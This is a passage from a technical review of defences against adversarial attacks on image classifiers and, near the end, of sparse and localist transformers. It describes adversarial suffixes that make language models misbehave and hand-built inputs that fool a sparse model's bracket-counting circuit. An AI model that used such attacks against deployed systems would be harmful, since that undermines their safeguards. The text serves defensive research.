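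VGG-16, an ordinary network, shares this weakness with BagNets. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps textures but destroys overall shapes, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. An ordinary network could in principle learn to reject scrambled objects if its training data included them, but a BagNet can do so only when the scrambling is visible within a single small square.

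BagNets are also ReLU networks, so Hein and colleagues' proof that confidence grows along almost any ray applies to them.

### Masking the image before an ordinary network

A defence against patches can work without small receptive fields. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers part of the image with a blank mask and then gives the whole masked image to an ordinary classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method tries masks in many positions. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough for at least one to cover the patch completely, wherever it is.

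The method first classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it checks each answer that differs from the majority by keeping the mask that produced it and adding each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. It accepts the answer if the classifier gives it every time. If no minority answer passes, the method returns the majority answer.

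To certify an image, the defender checks that the classifier is right under every pair of masks on the clean version. This takes 666 runs of the classifier, 36 with a single mask and 630 with two different ones. If all are right, the correct answer always wins:

- One of the first 36 masks covers the patch, so it gives the correct answer, and the 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong one.
- If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes the second round, because the first mask already covers the patch and every second mask leaves the classifier correct.
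- A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the correct answer.

On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy using a vision transformer. Its certified accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier certified defence. With a ResNet, it reached 81.6% and 53.0%, so the transformer explains only part of the improvement. Both networks' clean accuracy was within about one point of their accuracy without the defence.

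Like the small-field defences, PatchCleanser cannot protect against a change to the whole image, because no mask can cover it. The defender must also know the largest patch to expect. On 500 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image but 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. Allowing a single 1% patch to be any rectangle instead of a square reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

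### Small fields as a way to save time

PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. It has to run the whole classifier at least 36 times per image, while a small-field network can compute its local scores once and apply the defence to those. *PatchCURE*, by Xiang and colleagues, combines the two methods. The early part of the network has small fields and runs once. Double masking then removes blocks of the resulting features instead of blocks of pixels, so only the remaining layers run repeatedly. The designer can divide the network later to make the defence faster, but this usually makes it less accurate.

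Restricting attention to small groups of image pieces gives a vision transformer small receptive fields. The fastest versions of this design use small receptive fields throughout the network, except in a simple averaging step and a final linear layer. The table gives results on ImageNet for an adversarial patch covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Field, in pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
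|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no defence | Whole image | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, transformer | Whole image | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | Whole image | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, transformer | 224 by 16 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, transformer | 32 by 32 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
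| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower than in the original paper because these networks were trained without extra images. The last two rows use the same field size, but certified accuracy rose from 26.0% to 44.1%. Better training and double masking must account for the difference, so a 17-pixel field does not limit certified accuracy to PatchGuard's low figure. The best of these fast defences is still 14 points below PatchCleanser, which is nearly 90 times slower.

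Small fields are therefore still competitive where speed matters, but not where the aim is the highest certified accuracy. Later papers reflect this division. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls PatchCleanser the best certified defence for single-label images, and *CertMask* (2025) also treats it as the main method to improve on. *MRCert* (October 2026) instead names PatchCURE as the leading masking defence and builds on its small-field transformer. PatchGuard is also still a useful baseline. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) studies guarantees that the correct class stays among a network's top few answers. In its ImageNet comparison, PatchGuard had the highest certified accuracy when only the top answer counted, though not the highest clean accuracy.

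PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but its guarantees are strong only if the classifier stays accurate when parts of the image are masked. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026) tested it on 2,000 images of German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the images for a wide convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. After training with masks, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. These figures come from one training run per network, but gains of more than 50 points are too large to be due to chance. A designer who chooses PatchCleanser can keep an ordinary architecture but will probably need to retrain it with masks.

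## Training units to specialise and removing connections

A designer can also keep an ordinary architecture and either train each unit to respond mainly to one class or prune connections so that each unit depends on fewer inputs. Both methods are easier to add to an existing image classifier than RBF units or logic gates. Researchers have reported robustness gains from both, but the main test of class-selective units used a weak attack, and some kinds of pruning make networks easier to fool.

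### Rewarding selective units

Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \ln p_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term contains the network's average selectivity, $\mu_{SI}$. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units and a negative one penalises them. With $\alpha = 1$, raising $\mu_{SI}$ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the loss by 0.1, about as much as raising the correct class's probability from 0.50 to 0.55.

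The index depends on the average response to each class, so every training batch must contain several images per class. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and the 4,096-image batches used to train ResNet18 held about 20 images per class. Leavitt and Morcos say that extending the method to data sets with many more classes is an open problem.

They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. For each value of $\alpha$, they trained 20 copies each of ResNet18 and ResNet20 and five of ResNet50, all from different random starts. Since only $\alpha$ differed within each set, this is better evidence about selectivity than a comparison of unrelated networks.

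### Corrupted photographs and attacks give opposite results

Penalising selectivity improved accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% to 17% at $\alpha = -2$, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15 types, and ResNet20 improved on 14 of the 19 types tested on CIFAR-10. Rewarding selectivity had little effect on ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images up to $\alpha = 1$ and lowered it beyond that.

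Under FGSM and PGD, the more selective networks were more accurate. One sentence in the results states the opposite, but the figure captions, the rest of the paper and an earlier workshop version, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), all report that selectivity helped. More selective networks were usually less accurate on clean images, so they were also less accurate under very small perturbations and moved ahead as the perturbations grew. Higher clean accuracy therefore can't explain their advantage. The order was less consistent for the two most selective versions of ResNet20, which had lost a lot of clean accuracy.

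Leavitt and Morcos found that selectivity made no clear difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an earlier classifier had misclassified them. They used the 2,957 photographs from classes that also appear in Tiny ImageNet.

A designer who expects bad lighting or blurred pictures therefore has reason to penalise selectivity, but might reward it if they expect attacks. This conflict is specific to the method, since some other training methods improve both kinds of robustness. But when Stevinson and colleagues widened the bottleneck in their image classifiers, robustness to corruptions improved far more than robustness to attacks.

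None of these tests measured confidence on inputs that belong to no class. The reward depends only on responses to training images, so it gives no reason to expect low confidence on noise. The networks also use ReLUs, so their confidence can still grow without limit along a ray.

### How far the attack could reach

The PGD attack had a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063 per pixel, but a step size of only 0.0001. Starting from the original image, it would need about 630 steps to reach the edge of the budget. The only step count Leavitt and Morcos state is 40, in their analysis of the network's internal activity. In 40 steps, no pixel can change by more than 0.004, about 6% of the budget.

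If the accuracy tests used a similar number of steps, the PGD result applies to changes of about 1/255. Robustness at 1/255 may not hold at the usual 8/255, because selectivity might remove only the network-specific quirks that Crawford and colleagues found to matter mainly for very small changes. The FGSM tests covered larger changes, but with a single step.

Selective units could also mask gradients, because a ReLU unit that responds to only one class is off and passes no gradient for most images. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos made adversarial examples on networks trained with $\alpha = 0$ and tested them on networks trained with other values of $\alpha$. At larger perturbations, these examples fooled the selective networks less often than the unselective ones. They conclude that masking doesn't fully explain the benefit.

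As with k-winners-take-all, transfer attacks like these are weak evidence, because the selective networks may have differed more from the networks used to make the adversarial examples. A better test would be to attack each selective network directly at 8/255, using larger steps, random restarts and a gradient-free method, and compare the result with that of an adversarially trained network.

### Why selectivity might help

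Leavitt and Morcos base their explanation on three measurements. One is the size of the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input. The Jacobian was smaller in more selective networks, so tiny input changes had less effect on the output. But halving every logit would also halve the Jacobian of the logits without removing any adversarial example, so dividing the correct class's lead by the gradient would give a better measure.

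Leavitt and Morcos also measured how much each unit's sensitivity to small input changes varied across images. They computed the length of the unit's gradient on every image, then divided the standard deviation of these lengths by their mean. A unit with lengths of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four images scores 0, while one with lengths of 4, 0, 0 and 0 scores 1.73. Units in selective networks had higher scores and were less sensitive on average. Leavitt and Morcos infer that an attacker can't rely on the same units for every image. Part of this result follows from the training goal, however, because a unit that is off for most classes has a zero gradient on most images.

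Finally, they measured dimensionality, the share of a layer's directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its activity. More selective networks used fewer directions, in the early layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. Attacks changed the early layers' activity in more directions than ordinary corruptions did, and both affected more directions in less selective networks. On this account, a distributed code gives an attacker more directions to exploit.

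Spreading information over many units could still help with corruption, because independent noise in the units mostly cancels when a later layer combines them, just as random pixel noise mostly cancels within a single unit. Cancellation explains the corruption result better than the attack result, since the effects of a coordinated attack don't cancel and relying on a single unit would give no more protection against it than spreading the information would.

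Adversarial training also raised selectivity, and stronger training raised it more. This trend became clear only after Leavitt and Morcos excluded units that no longer responded to any input. These units have a selectivity index of zero and became more common as training got stronger. Leavitt and Morcos call the relationship between selectivity and robustness bidirectional. But adversarial training changes many things, including the amount of superposition in small networks, so higher selectivity could be a by-product of robustness instead of a cause.

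### When fewer weights help

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, and then retrains the rest. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) begins with linear classifiers, where the effect of pruning on robustness depends on the norm that limits the attacker. The smallest input change that reaches the decision boundary is the score divided by $\sum_i |w_i|$ under the max norm, and by $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ under the Euclidean norm. Small weights add much more to the first divisor than to the second.

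Suppose two classes differ by 1 in each of four pixels and by 0.1 in each of 96 others, with the boundary halfway between them. A classifier can give the four pixels weights of 1 and the others weights of 0.1, or it can drop the 96 small weights.

| Classifier | Score | Max-norm change needed | Euclidean change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 weights | 2.48 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| Four weights | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

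Pruning nearly triples the change needed in max norm and slightly reduces the change needed in Euclidean norm. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they pruned linear digit classifiers. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies similar reasoning to features computed before classification. It compares principal component analysis (PCA), whose features usually depend on every pixel, with sparse PCA, whose features depend on only a few. Classifiers using the sparse features lost accuracy more gradually under attack.

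Adversarial training can produce sparsity for the same reason. Training a linear classifier on max-norm attacks penalises the sum of its absolute weights, which pushes small weights towards zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that max-norm adversarial training also made the input gradients of nonlinear networks sparser, and that larger attack budgets increased the effect. Neither Euclidean adversarial training nor weight decay did this. Sparse gradients therefore seem to be a response to max-norm attacks rather than a general feature of robust networks.

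For nonlinear networks, Guo and colleagues started from a known guarantee. If $z_y - z_k$ is the correct class's lead over class $k$, and $L_k$ is the fastest rate at which that lead can change near the image, no attack smaller than

$$\min_{k \ne y} \frac{z_y - z_k}{L_k}$$

can change the answer, as long as it stays within the region where $L_k$ applies. They proved that removing weights at random lowers an upper bound on the average $L_k$. The proof doesn't settle whether pruning improves robustness, because removing weights can also reduce the lead, and retraining can enlarge the weights that remain.

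Their experiments covered two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10. Moderate pruning made all four more robust under both norms, but heavy pruning reversed the gain, often before clean accuracy fell. Removing 99% of the weights from one ready-made digit network lowered its accuracy under FGSM from 78.9% to 67.9% and reduced the average Euclidean change needed to fool it from 2.72 to 1.74.

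The max-norm attacks took only one gradient step, with or without a random start. The two Euclidean attacks searched over many steps for the smallest harmful change, so they are better evidence. Guo and colleagues also mention two studies from the same period that reached opposite conclusions about pruning.

### The same weights arranged in three ways

Much of the disagreement about pruning may come from counting zero weights without considering where they are. Suppose a layer has four units that receive the same four inputs, and an attacker can change each input by $\epsilon$. The table compares three arrangements of the weights, with the squared weights adding up to 4 in each.

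| Arrangement | Non-zero weights | Largest change in any unit |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight is 0.5 | 16 | $2\epsilon$ |
| Each unit keeps one weight of 1 | 4 | $\epsilon$ |
| One unit keeps four weights of 1 | 4 | $4\epsilon$ |

The last two arrangements are equally sparse, but one halves the attacker's effect on a unit and the other doubles it.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, derived a bound that contains both effects. If a layer has $h$ inputs and $h$ units, only $k_\nu$ of the units have non-zero weights, those units have equal sums of absolute weights, and each has $k_r$ non-zero weights, the bound simplifies to

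$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}}{k_\nu}\,\|W\|_F$$

The left side is the largest sum of absolute weights in any unit, and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. The bound falls when each unit has fewer weights and rises when fewer units are active. For the first two arrangements in the table, the bound equals the true values of 2 and 1. For the third it is 8, twice the true value.

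Engineers often prefer to remove whole units because this speeds up a network on ordinary hardware. Barsbey and colleagues therefore trained networks to concentrate their weights in a few units, or in a few directions across units. In their fully connected networks, they held the sum of the squared weights fixed, so the weights' overall size couldn't explain the result. They attacked the networks with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

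Concentration lowered robust accuracy, both in absolute terms and as a share of clean accuracy. The result held for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and under adversarial training at 8/255. Concentration also made the networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. Increasing the total weight without concentrating it made ordinary attacks more effective but did not increase vulnerability to universal perturbations. This supports the idea that concentration creates a few very sensitive directions, which an attacker can exploit in any image.

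Removing whole units still involves a trade-off. Among adversarially trained ResNet18s, the unpruned ordinary network had the highest clean and robust accuracy, but the network trained to concentrate its weights kept much more of both under heavy pruning. Barsbey and colleagues reduced the damage by setting the amount of pruning separately for each layer and by discouraging large differences among the strongest units.

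This result is compatible with the one on class selectivity, because a layer can have many units with similar total weights, each selective for a different class, or a few dominant units that respond to every class.

### Sparse activity and shared routes

Removing connections doesn't necessarily make units more local. *Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks* reports that sparsely connected networks form distributed representations. In networks with 10,000 hidden units, most units were off for any given image whether the connections were sparse or dense.

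Guo and colleagues made activity sparser directly, by penalising the size of the units' responses. The table shows their results on MNIST. The share of inactive units covers only the units that feed the last layer, and the final column gives the average change, in Euclidean distance, needed to fool the network.

| Network | Inactive units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
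| Fully connected | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| Fully connected | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| Fully connected | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| Convolutional | 98% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Convolutional | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Both networks were most robust at an intermediate level, although clean accuracy hardly changed. The best level differed between them, so a designer would have to find it by testing each network with adversarial attacks.

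Another way to get sparse activity is to let units compete to represent the image. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* put a classifier on top of a layer of such units and compared it, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with ordinary networks that had the same number of trainable weights, similar accuracy and similarly reliable confidence. The competing layer provided some defence against attacks. The careful matching makes this a better comparison than most, but competition among units can also disrupt gradients, as it did with k-winners-take-all.

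Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, measured whether different classes depend on different hidden units, which is closer to locality. Their digit classifiers had one hidden layer of 20 units. For each class, they estimated how much information about the answer passed through a set of units and not through the rest. They then ranked the units by repeatedly removing the least important one. They call a network "smeared" if the same units carry information about many classes.

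They trained 100 networks at each of several dropout rates and tested them with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3. Less smeared networks were more robust. Dropout increased smearing at most of the rates tested and improved robustness only slightly, at rates of about 0.035 to 0.05. Dropout is therefore not a reliable way to separate classes, although Gale and colleagues found that high dropout rates produced more local units in a different task.

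A second measure in the same study, based on weights instead of units, gave the opposite result. Sardar and colleagues estimated how much each weight mattered to each class and correlated these estimates between classes. Networks in which the same weights mattered to every class were more robust (correlation 0.42). This measure was almost unrelated to smearing (correlation 0.08), so "separate functions" can mean quite different things under different measures. The 0.08 correlation was still statistically significant because there were so many networks, so a significant link between smearing and robustness isn't necessarily a strong one either. Sardar and colleagues also did not control smearing during training, so something else could have caused both smearing and robustness.

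### How much pruning adds to adversarial training

In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods for making networks both small and robust. The methods aim to preserve robustness while removing weights, and almost all use adversarial training, so a robust pruned network is not evidence that pruning made it robust. The original papers used different attacks, which made their results hard to compare, so Piras and colleagues re-tested the methods with AutoAttack and another attack that tunes its own settings. According to Barsbey and colleagues, this benchmark and an earlier one showed only marginal benefits over removing the smallest weights.

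Pruning can reduce overfitting during adversarial training. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) found that sparse networks had a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. Their robust accuracy on new images was comparable to that of dense networks, and training took less computation. A smaller gap alone doesn't mean a network is harder to fool, because the gap can also shrink when the network does worse on the training images.

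*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports a clearer advantage from removing connections. Its network, with 80% of the weights removed, was more accurate than a dense network at nearly every strength of FGSM and PGD attack, on two collections of images in different styles. But the dense network was trained without the paper's method for handling different styles, so sparsity was not the only difference. A dense network trained with that method would be a better control.

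### A robust code without local units

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, made networks harder to fool without making their units more local. The idea came from recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. If one ranks the independent directions of variation in those neurons' activity from largest to smallest, the variance along the $n$th direction is roughly proportional to $1/n$. If the variance declined faster, a few directions would dominate. If it declines too slowly, fine details carry so much weight that small changes in the image can cause large changes in the representation.

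To impose this pattern on a layer of $N$ units, Nassar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{n \ge 10} \left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)\right]$$

Here $\lambda_n$ is the variance along the $n$th direction, $\gamma_n$ is its target and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The targets follow $1/n$, starting from the layer's measured tenth variance. If the tenth variance is 0.3, the target for the thirtieth is 0.1. A thirtieth variance of 0.2 would then add 2 to the sum, while one of 0.05 would add 0.25, because the last term penalises only variances above their targets.

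This penalty does not depend on whether the code is local, because rotating a layer's activity mixes the units together but leaves every $\lambda_n$ the same. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from the shape of the whole code, not from what individual units represent.

On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units became significantly more robust to FGSM and PGD without any adversarial training, though Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that the best defences are far more effective. The network's activity varied in many more directions than that of the ordinary network. Low dimensionality, which is part of Leavitt and Morcos's explanation for the robustness of selective networks, is therefore not necessary for robustness.

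In a network with three fully connected hidden layers, shaping only the last layer had no effect on robustness, but shaping all three improved it. When Nassar and colleagues forced the middle layer to vary equally in every direction, the network became easier to fool, and correcting the last layer did not reverse this. In a convolutional network, shaping the last layer alone worked about as well as shaping them all.

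The PGD results may overstate the benefit. The attack took 40 steps, but the update rule printed in the paper uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, as did the attack that failed on de Alfaro's ReLU network. With a step size of 0.01, a pixel whose gradient stays at 0.01 would move by only 0.004 in total. A re-test should use the sign or rescale the gradient at each step.

Nassar and colleagues also compared their method with a direct penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This simpler penalty made networks more robust to attacks even though the networks' activity did not follow the $1/n$ pattern.

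## Localist training and sparse connections in language models

Researchers have recently tried adding a locality penalty to transformers, the networks behind current language models, and removing connections from them. The goal of both methods is to make the models easier to understand. The researchers have not systematically tested whether either method makes the models harder to fool. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position, an attention head scores the tokens available to it, and softmax turns the scores into weights that set how much information the head takes from each token.

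### Keeping attention inside a block

Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs*, divides the input into blocks, such as entities, relations or time expressions, and tries to make each head attend only to the block relevant to the current token. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \alpha_i^{(h)}\Big(\|W_{Q,i}^{(h)}\|_F + \|W_{K,i}^{(h)}\|_F\Big) + \beta\,\|W_V\|_F^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss. $W_{Q,i}^{(h)}$ and $W_{K,i}^{(h)}$ are the weights for block $i$ that head $h$ uses to compute its scores, and $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the strength of the penalty on them. The last term is ordinary weight decay. Because the norms in the middle term aren't squared, the penalty can push a whole block of weights to exactly zero instead of just shrinking it.

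Diederich's main theorem gives the penalty needed to remove every wrong block:

$$\lambda = \frac{C'}{\tau}\, e^{-\delta/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before softmax, the margin $\delta$ is the amount by which the right block outscores the others, and $C'$ depends on the data and the loss. A follow-up, Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, bounds the attention that escapes. If each of $n$ tokens outside the right block scores at least $\delta$ below the best token inside it, their combined weight is at most

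$$\frac{n\,e^{-\delta/\tau}}{1 + n\,e^{-\delta/\tau}}$$

With 59 outside tokens and Diederich's suggested localist settings, $\delta = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, at most about a ten-millionth of the attention can go to the outside tokens. With the suggested distributed settings, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the limit is 98%. Diederich also states a simpler limit of $e^{-\delta/\tau}$, but that doesn't follow, because it omits the factor $n$, the number of outside tokens.

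The theorem assumes a smooth loss, bounded inputs, blocks that aren't too correlated and, most importantly, a margin $\delta$ by which the right block outscores the others. Given that margin, the bound follows from softmax alone, whatever the penalty. The proof doesn't show that training will produce the margin, and the penalty may make it harder to achieve, since smaller weights give smaller scores. The margin is also formally defined for only a few representative tokens per block, called anchors, while the bound requires it for every outside token.

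The follow-up has a more basic problem. Its blocks are groups of token positions, but a standard transformer uses the same query and key weights at every position, so no part of those weights belongs to a particular block.

### The locality dial and its first test

The penalty is part of the training loss, so changing its strength after training has no effect on the model. Users can still change only the temperature. Diederich nevertheless calls the penalty strengths a "locality dial" and says that users can turn it after training.

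In the first experiment reported in *AILA*, Diederich (2025) trained a separate model for each of five dial settings. Each model had two layers, three heads per layer and about 23 million parameters, and learned from about two million tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The "semantic" blocks were runs of five consecutive tokens. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, and a value of 5 is like choosing among five equally likely words.

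| Dial | Attention entropy (bits) | Fidelity | Test perplexity | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (localist) | 5.36 | 5.40 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 2.23 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 1.61 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0.0 (distributed) | 7.18 | 1.07 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Diederich concludes that a setting of 0.6 gives the best performance while making the model more interpretable. But its perplexity is only 0.01 lower than at 0.0, and the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.1. The gain in locality is also tiny. The attention entropy of 7.14 bits at 0.6 is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 141 tokens, compared with 145 at 0.0. Only the setting of 1.0 made attention much more concentrated, equivalent to 41 tokens, and it nearly doubled the perplexity.

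The baseline was the same framework, including its block-based position encoding, with the penalty set to zero. Diederich infers that the framework itself does not reduce performance, but showing this would require a comparison with an ordinary transformer.

The scores are also suspiciously good. No model can predict 84% of the next words in ordinary English prose, because the text often allows several continuations. The models may have had access to the word they were predicting. A language model normally attends only to the current token and earlier ones. In Diederich's 200-token samples, this would limit the average attention entropy to 6.2 bits, but the reported values reach 7.18. Unless the samples came from longer inputs, attention must have covered later tokens, and the perplexities would then partly measure copying. I would not use this table to support any claim about how much locality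 hurts performance.

Even if measured correctly, entropy shows only how widely a head spreads its attention. It doesn't show whether the chosen tokens are meaningful or whether any unit stands for a single concept, so these models aren't localist in the sense psychologists debated. Fidelity is meant to be the share of attention on the right tokens, which can't exceed 1, but Diederich's weighted version reaches 5.40. Attention can also concentrate for reasons unrelated to content. In a small transformer in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), nearly all attention went to a few fixed positions near the start of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink.

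### Blocks that follow the text

In *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) moved to GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on a book by the same author. A block now began wherever neighbouring tokens had dissimilar representations. The new penalty multiplied each attention weight by the distance between the two tokens' blocks, so the earlier threshold formula doesn't apply to it.

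Over five training runs per version, perplexity averaged 7.57 without a penalty and 9.27 with the full penalty in every layer. The best compromise, with a perplexity of 7.87, scaled the penalty in layer $\ell$ by $(\ell/11)^5$, which is 0.02 in layer 5 and 1 in the last layer. Perplexity also depended heavily on the choice of blocks, rising to about 49.5 with fixed five-token blocks.

The compromise sacrificed little, partly because it changed so little. Its average entropy was 2.43 bits, compared with 2.42 without a penalty, and fidelity rose only from 0.12 to 0.19, while the full penalty raised it to 0.51. In Diederich's example sentence, the last layer's attention from the final full stop put 58.4% of its weight on the opening words, "The neural network", and 18.2% on its own block. Diederich takes this to mean that the model based its decision on the subject of the sentence, but an attention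 sink would produce the same pattern. Diederich acknowledges that human studies are still needed and that nobody has yet validated adjusting the dial without retraining.

Diederich's experiments don't include attacks on a model, and the penalty gives little reason to expect robustness. Softmax never makes an attention weight exactly zero, and each layer can pass on information from tokens that earlier layers attended to. PatchGuard counts the outputs that an adversarial patch could reach, but a designer can't do the same for a hostile word here. The penalty also wouldn't reduce attention to a hostile word inside the relevant block.

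### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed connections instead. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

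To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could reach a loss of 0.15 while everything else stayed frozen at its average activity. That loss is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 0.86. They counted each circuit's edges, the non-zero weights connecting its parts. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction loss. The quotation-mark circuit needed only nine edges. One neuron detected the opening mark, another registered its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string.

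Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use, because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the size limit and the extra computation as obstacles.

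Later work supports part of the interpretability claim. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when each removal mattered, and tested the rules on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models had no short explanation.

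The circuits are less trustworthy. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that they were smaller. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. On another task, many circuits failed on a type of sentence that the full model usually got right. The replication froze the rest of the model at zero instead of at its average, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Its results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training.

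In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited neuron activity instead of weights. In each layer of a small model trained on children's stories, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons could respond to a token. A language model used short descriptions of the neurons to predict when they would respond. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Because this design uses k-winners-take-all, a robustness test would have to guard against gradient masking.

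### A circuit that people understood and fooled

Gao and colleagues made a few adversarial inputs by hand. One of their circuits predicts whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.20, so the circuit correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the circuit predicts only one. A code comment with many unmatched opening brackets can cause the opposite error by raising the average for a flat list.

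Both tricks fooled the sparse model. The long list also fooled dense models of similar ability, so sparse training hadn't removed this weakness. But it had made the weakness easier to find, which helps attackers as well as developers. These isolated examples don't show whether sparse models are more or less robust overall.

The bracket circuit shows why interpretability isn't evidence of robustness. People could follow every step of its method, but the method was unreliable. Circuit size is also measured on ordinary inputs with the rest of the model frozen, but an attacker can choose unusual inputs that activate the rest.

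The test is still worth running because, if interference between overlapping features causes much of the vulnerability, removing it could help. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights ensure that the model's parts have few interactions and no interference weights. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

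The nearest evidence comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which inserted sparse autoencoders into two existing language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The attacks added a suffix, a string of tokens chosen to make a model misbehave, to the prompt. Suffixes made for the original model worked less often on the altered one when the autoencoder was sparser. The attacks were mainly transferred from the original model rather than designed for the altered one, so the result is weak evidence of robustness.

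### What a test on text should vary and measure

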